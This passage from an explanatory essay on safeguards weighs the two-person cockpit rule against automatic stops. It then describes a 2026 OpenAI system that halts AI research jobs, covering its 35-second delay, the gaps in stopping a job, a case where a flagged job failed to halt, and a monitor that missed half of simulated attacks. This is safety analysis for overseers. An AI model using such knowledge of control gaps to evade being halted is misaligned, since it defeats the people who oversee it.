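The method from the invented plant only partly applies to this case. The second person is usually a cabin crew member who is already on board, so the rule puts nobody new at risk and costs almost nothing in wages. It could still take someone away from an emergency in the cabin, which is why EASA advises against using the senior crew member. The second person cannot fly the aircraft. Their main job is to recognise that the pilot is in trouble and open the door, which makes the pilot outside a standby operator who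 can arrive in time.

The benefit is harder to estimate. The estimate quoted earlier was up to 0.45 medical incapacitations per million flight hours. If one pilot is alone for ten minutes of each flight, that comes to at most one incapacitation of a lone pilot per 13 million flights, and few of those would end in a crash, since the autopilot keeps flying. The airline has to compare this with the chance that the second person causes a disaster, as in Sagan's first objection to adding guards, or that opening the door more often lets an attacker in. Nobody can measure the difference between two such small probabilities from one airline's records. A small change in either guess reverses the answer, so it is not surprising that the advice went back and forth.

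The British questions are more useful here. One of the method's principles is that people needed for recovery must be able to attend in time. The Germanwings captain was a few steps away, but he spent the descent trying to get through the cockpit door. An assessor would have found this weakness, without calculating any probabilities, by asking how a pilot outside the cockpit would get back in if the other pilot could not or would not open the door.

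By 2026 EASA also had a decade of experience to draw on. It cited evidence from countries that require two people in the cockpit at all times, such as the United States, China and Japan, and from European airlines that had adopted the practice voluntarily. It concluded that the practice works when airlines support it with suitable crew selection, training and procedures, and that it has not introduced risks that outweigh the danger of a pilot being locked out.

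### Automatic stops as the alternative

The armoured cockpit door is an automatic safeguard built to keep hijackers out, and it worked as designed in 2015 when it kept out the captain. Any automatic stop is similarly limited to the kinds of trouble its designers anticipated, although it acts quickly and without fatigue.

OpenAI introduced Control Room, a software system, in November 2026. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes it as a central system that tracks the AI jobs on the company's research computers and halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Raj (2026) explains the steps in *Stopped in 35 secs*. Every job gets an identification number and sends it with each request to a model. The program running the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue, and refuses the request if a monitoring system has ended the job. The 35-second delay comes from storing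 permissions temporarily, which the system needs to do to handle so many requests, and OpenAI is working to remove it. If Control Room fails, every request is refused.

Refusing everything is a sensible default when stopping a job harms nobody. However, a vessel half full of hot reactants may still need cooling after the feed stops, and an aircraft in flight cannot stop. Even computer jobs may not stop completely. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the rest of the job's program may keep running, although it gets no more output from the model. It adds that OpenAI has given no figures on how often the system has stopped jobs or how many stops were false alarms.

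The 35 seconds begin when Control Room receives the order, so they exclude the time needed to notice a problem and decide what to do. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* describes a case from September, before the launch. An automatic monitor flagged a training job within 15 minutes, and a person began looking into it three minutes later. OpenAI expected the job to stop automatically, but it did not. Staff were unsure whether to end it and took two and a half hours to do so by hand. SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI gives its responders 30 minutes to prove that a serious alert is a false alarm; otherwise, they must pause the job. If an alert took 15 minutes to arrive and the responders used all 30 minutes, the 35-second stop would make up about 1% of the total time.

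A second automatic monitor, like a second operator, does not reduce the risk from a blind spot it shares with the first. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that one company's monitor, run ten times on 40 simulated attacks, missed half of them in every run.

At the invented plant, the comparison between the shutdown and the blind check therefore depends on the assumption that the shutdown covers 80% of the controller's dangerous errors. If it covered less than about 69%, the blind check would save more lives. The errors it does not cover may also be the ones that people find hardest to see. If the operator missed 25% of those errors and 6.25% of the others, the average would still be 10%, but the shutdown would let through 50 explosions instead of 21. Expected deaths would rise from 62 to about 152, compared with 96 for the blind check.

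Using both a blind check by a second operator and an automatic shutdown is safer than using either alone. If the errors that the shutdown misses are no harder for people to see than the rest, adding the blind check cuts the expected deaths from 62 to 20. But the second operator costs about $27 million for each death prevented, compared with $6 million without a shutdown. If a company already has a good shutdown, a second operator helps most by watching for errors the shutdown was not designed to stop.
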